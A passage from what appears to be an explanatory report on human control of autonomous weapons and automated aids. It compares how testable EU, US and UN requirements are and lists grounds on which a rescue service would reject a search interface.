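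The United Nations talks have produced even more general language. In 2019 the expert group adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. But the group admitted that the "type and degree of human–machine interaction required" still needed clarification (quoted in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2020). In 2025 the group's chair circulated a working draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

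Some of these demands translate into tests much more easily than others.

| Demand | Where it comes from | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can stop the system safely | EU | Yes. Order a stop at peak load, then measure the delay and check the system's state |
| The weapon finishes its attacks within a set time | US | Yes, once the commander has set the time |
| The operator can detect anomalies | EU | Yes, with planted errors, but the Act sets no pass mark |
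| Trained operators readily understand the interface | US | Partly, with questions about what the screen means |
| The operator remains aware of automation bias | EU | Only weakly, because people can describe the bias and still show it |
| Appropriate human judgment or control | US and UN | Not until somebody defines "appropriate" for a particular weapon and use |

Vague requirements for human judgment can be reasonable, since a missile defence system needs different rules from a search drone, and American officials have argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. But the vagueness does harm when nobody fills in the details later. For a system like Patriot, a testable requirement might be that trained crews, given one minute and their normal screen, hold fire on at least 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled, while still engaging a stated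 share of real missiles. People could dispute those numbers, but testers could check whether a crew had met them.

### Grounds for rejecting an interface

The rescue service should reject the search interface, or send it back for changes, if any of these is true:

- **The evidence is missing.** Before an action that nobody can undo, the operator cannot find the fact that would show it to be wrong.
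- **Too many errors could get through.** The upper limit on the miss rate, and not just the rate seen in the test, exceeds what the service agreed to accept.
- **Operators catch errors too late.** They notice most of the planted errors, but only after the aircraft have left or the fuel has run low.
- **The aid makes people worse at catching errors.** They find fewer planted errors in the data with the new interface than with the old one.
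- **Performance collapses at the peak or late in the shift**, even if the average for the whole shift is good.
- **The operator cannot stop the system in time** while handling a normal peak load.
- **The case for it rests on questionnaires.** Operators report low workload, high awareness and plenty of trust, but nobody has counted what they missed.
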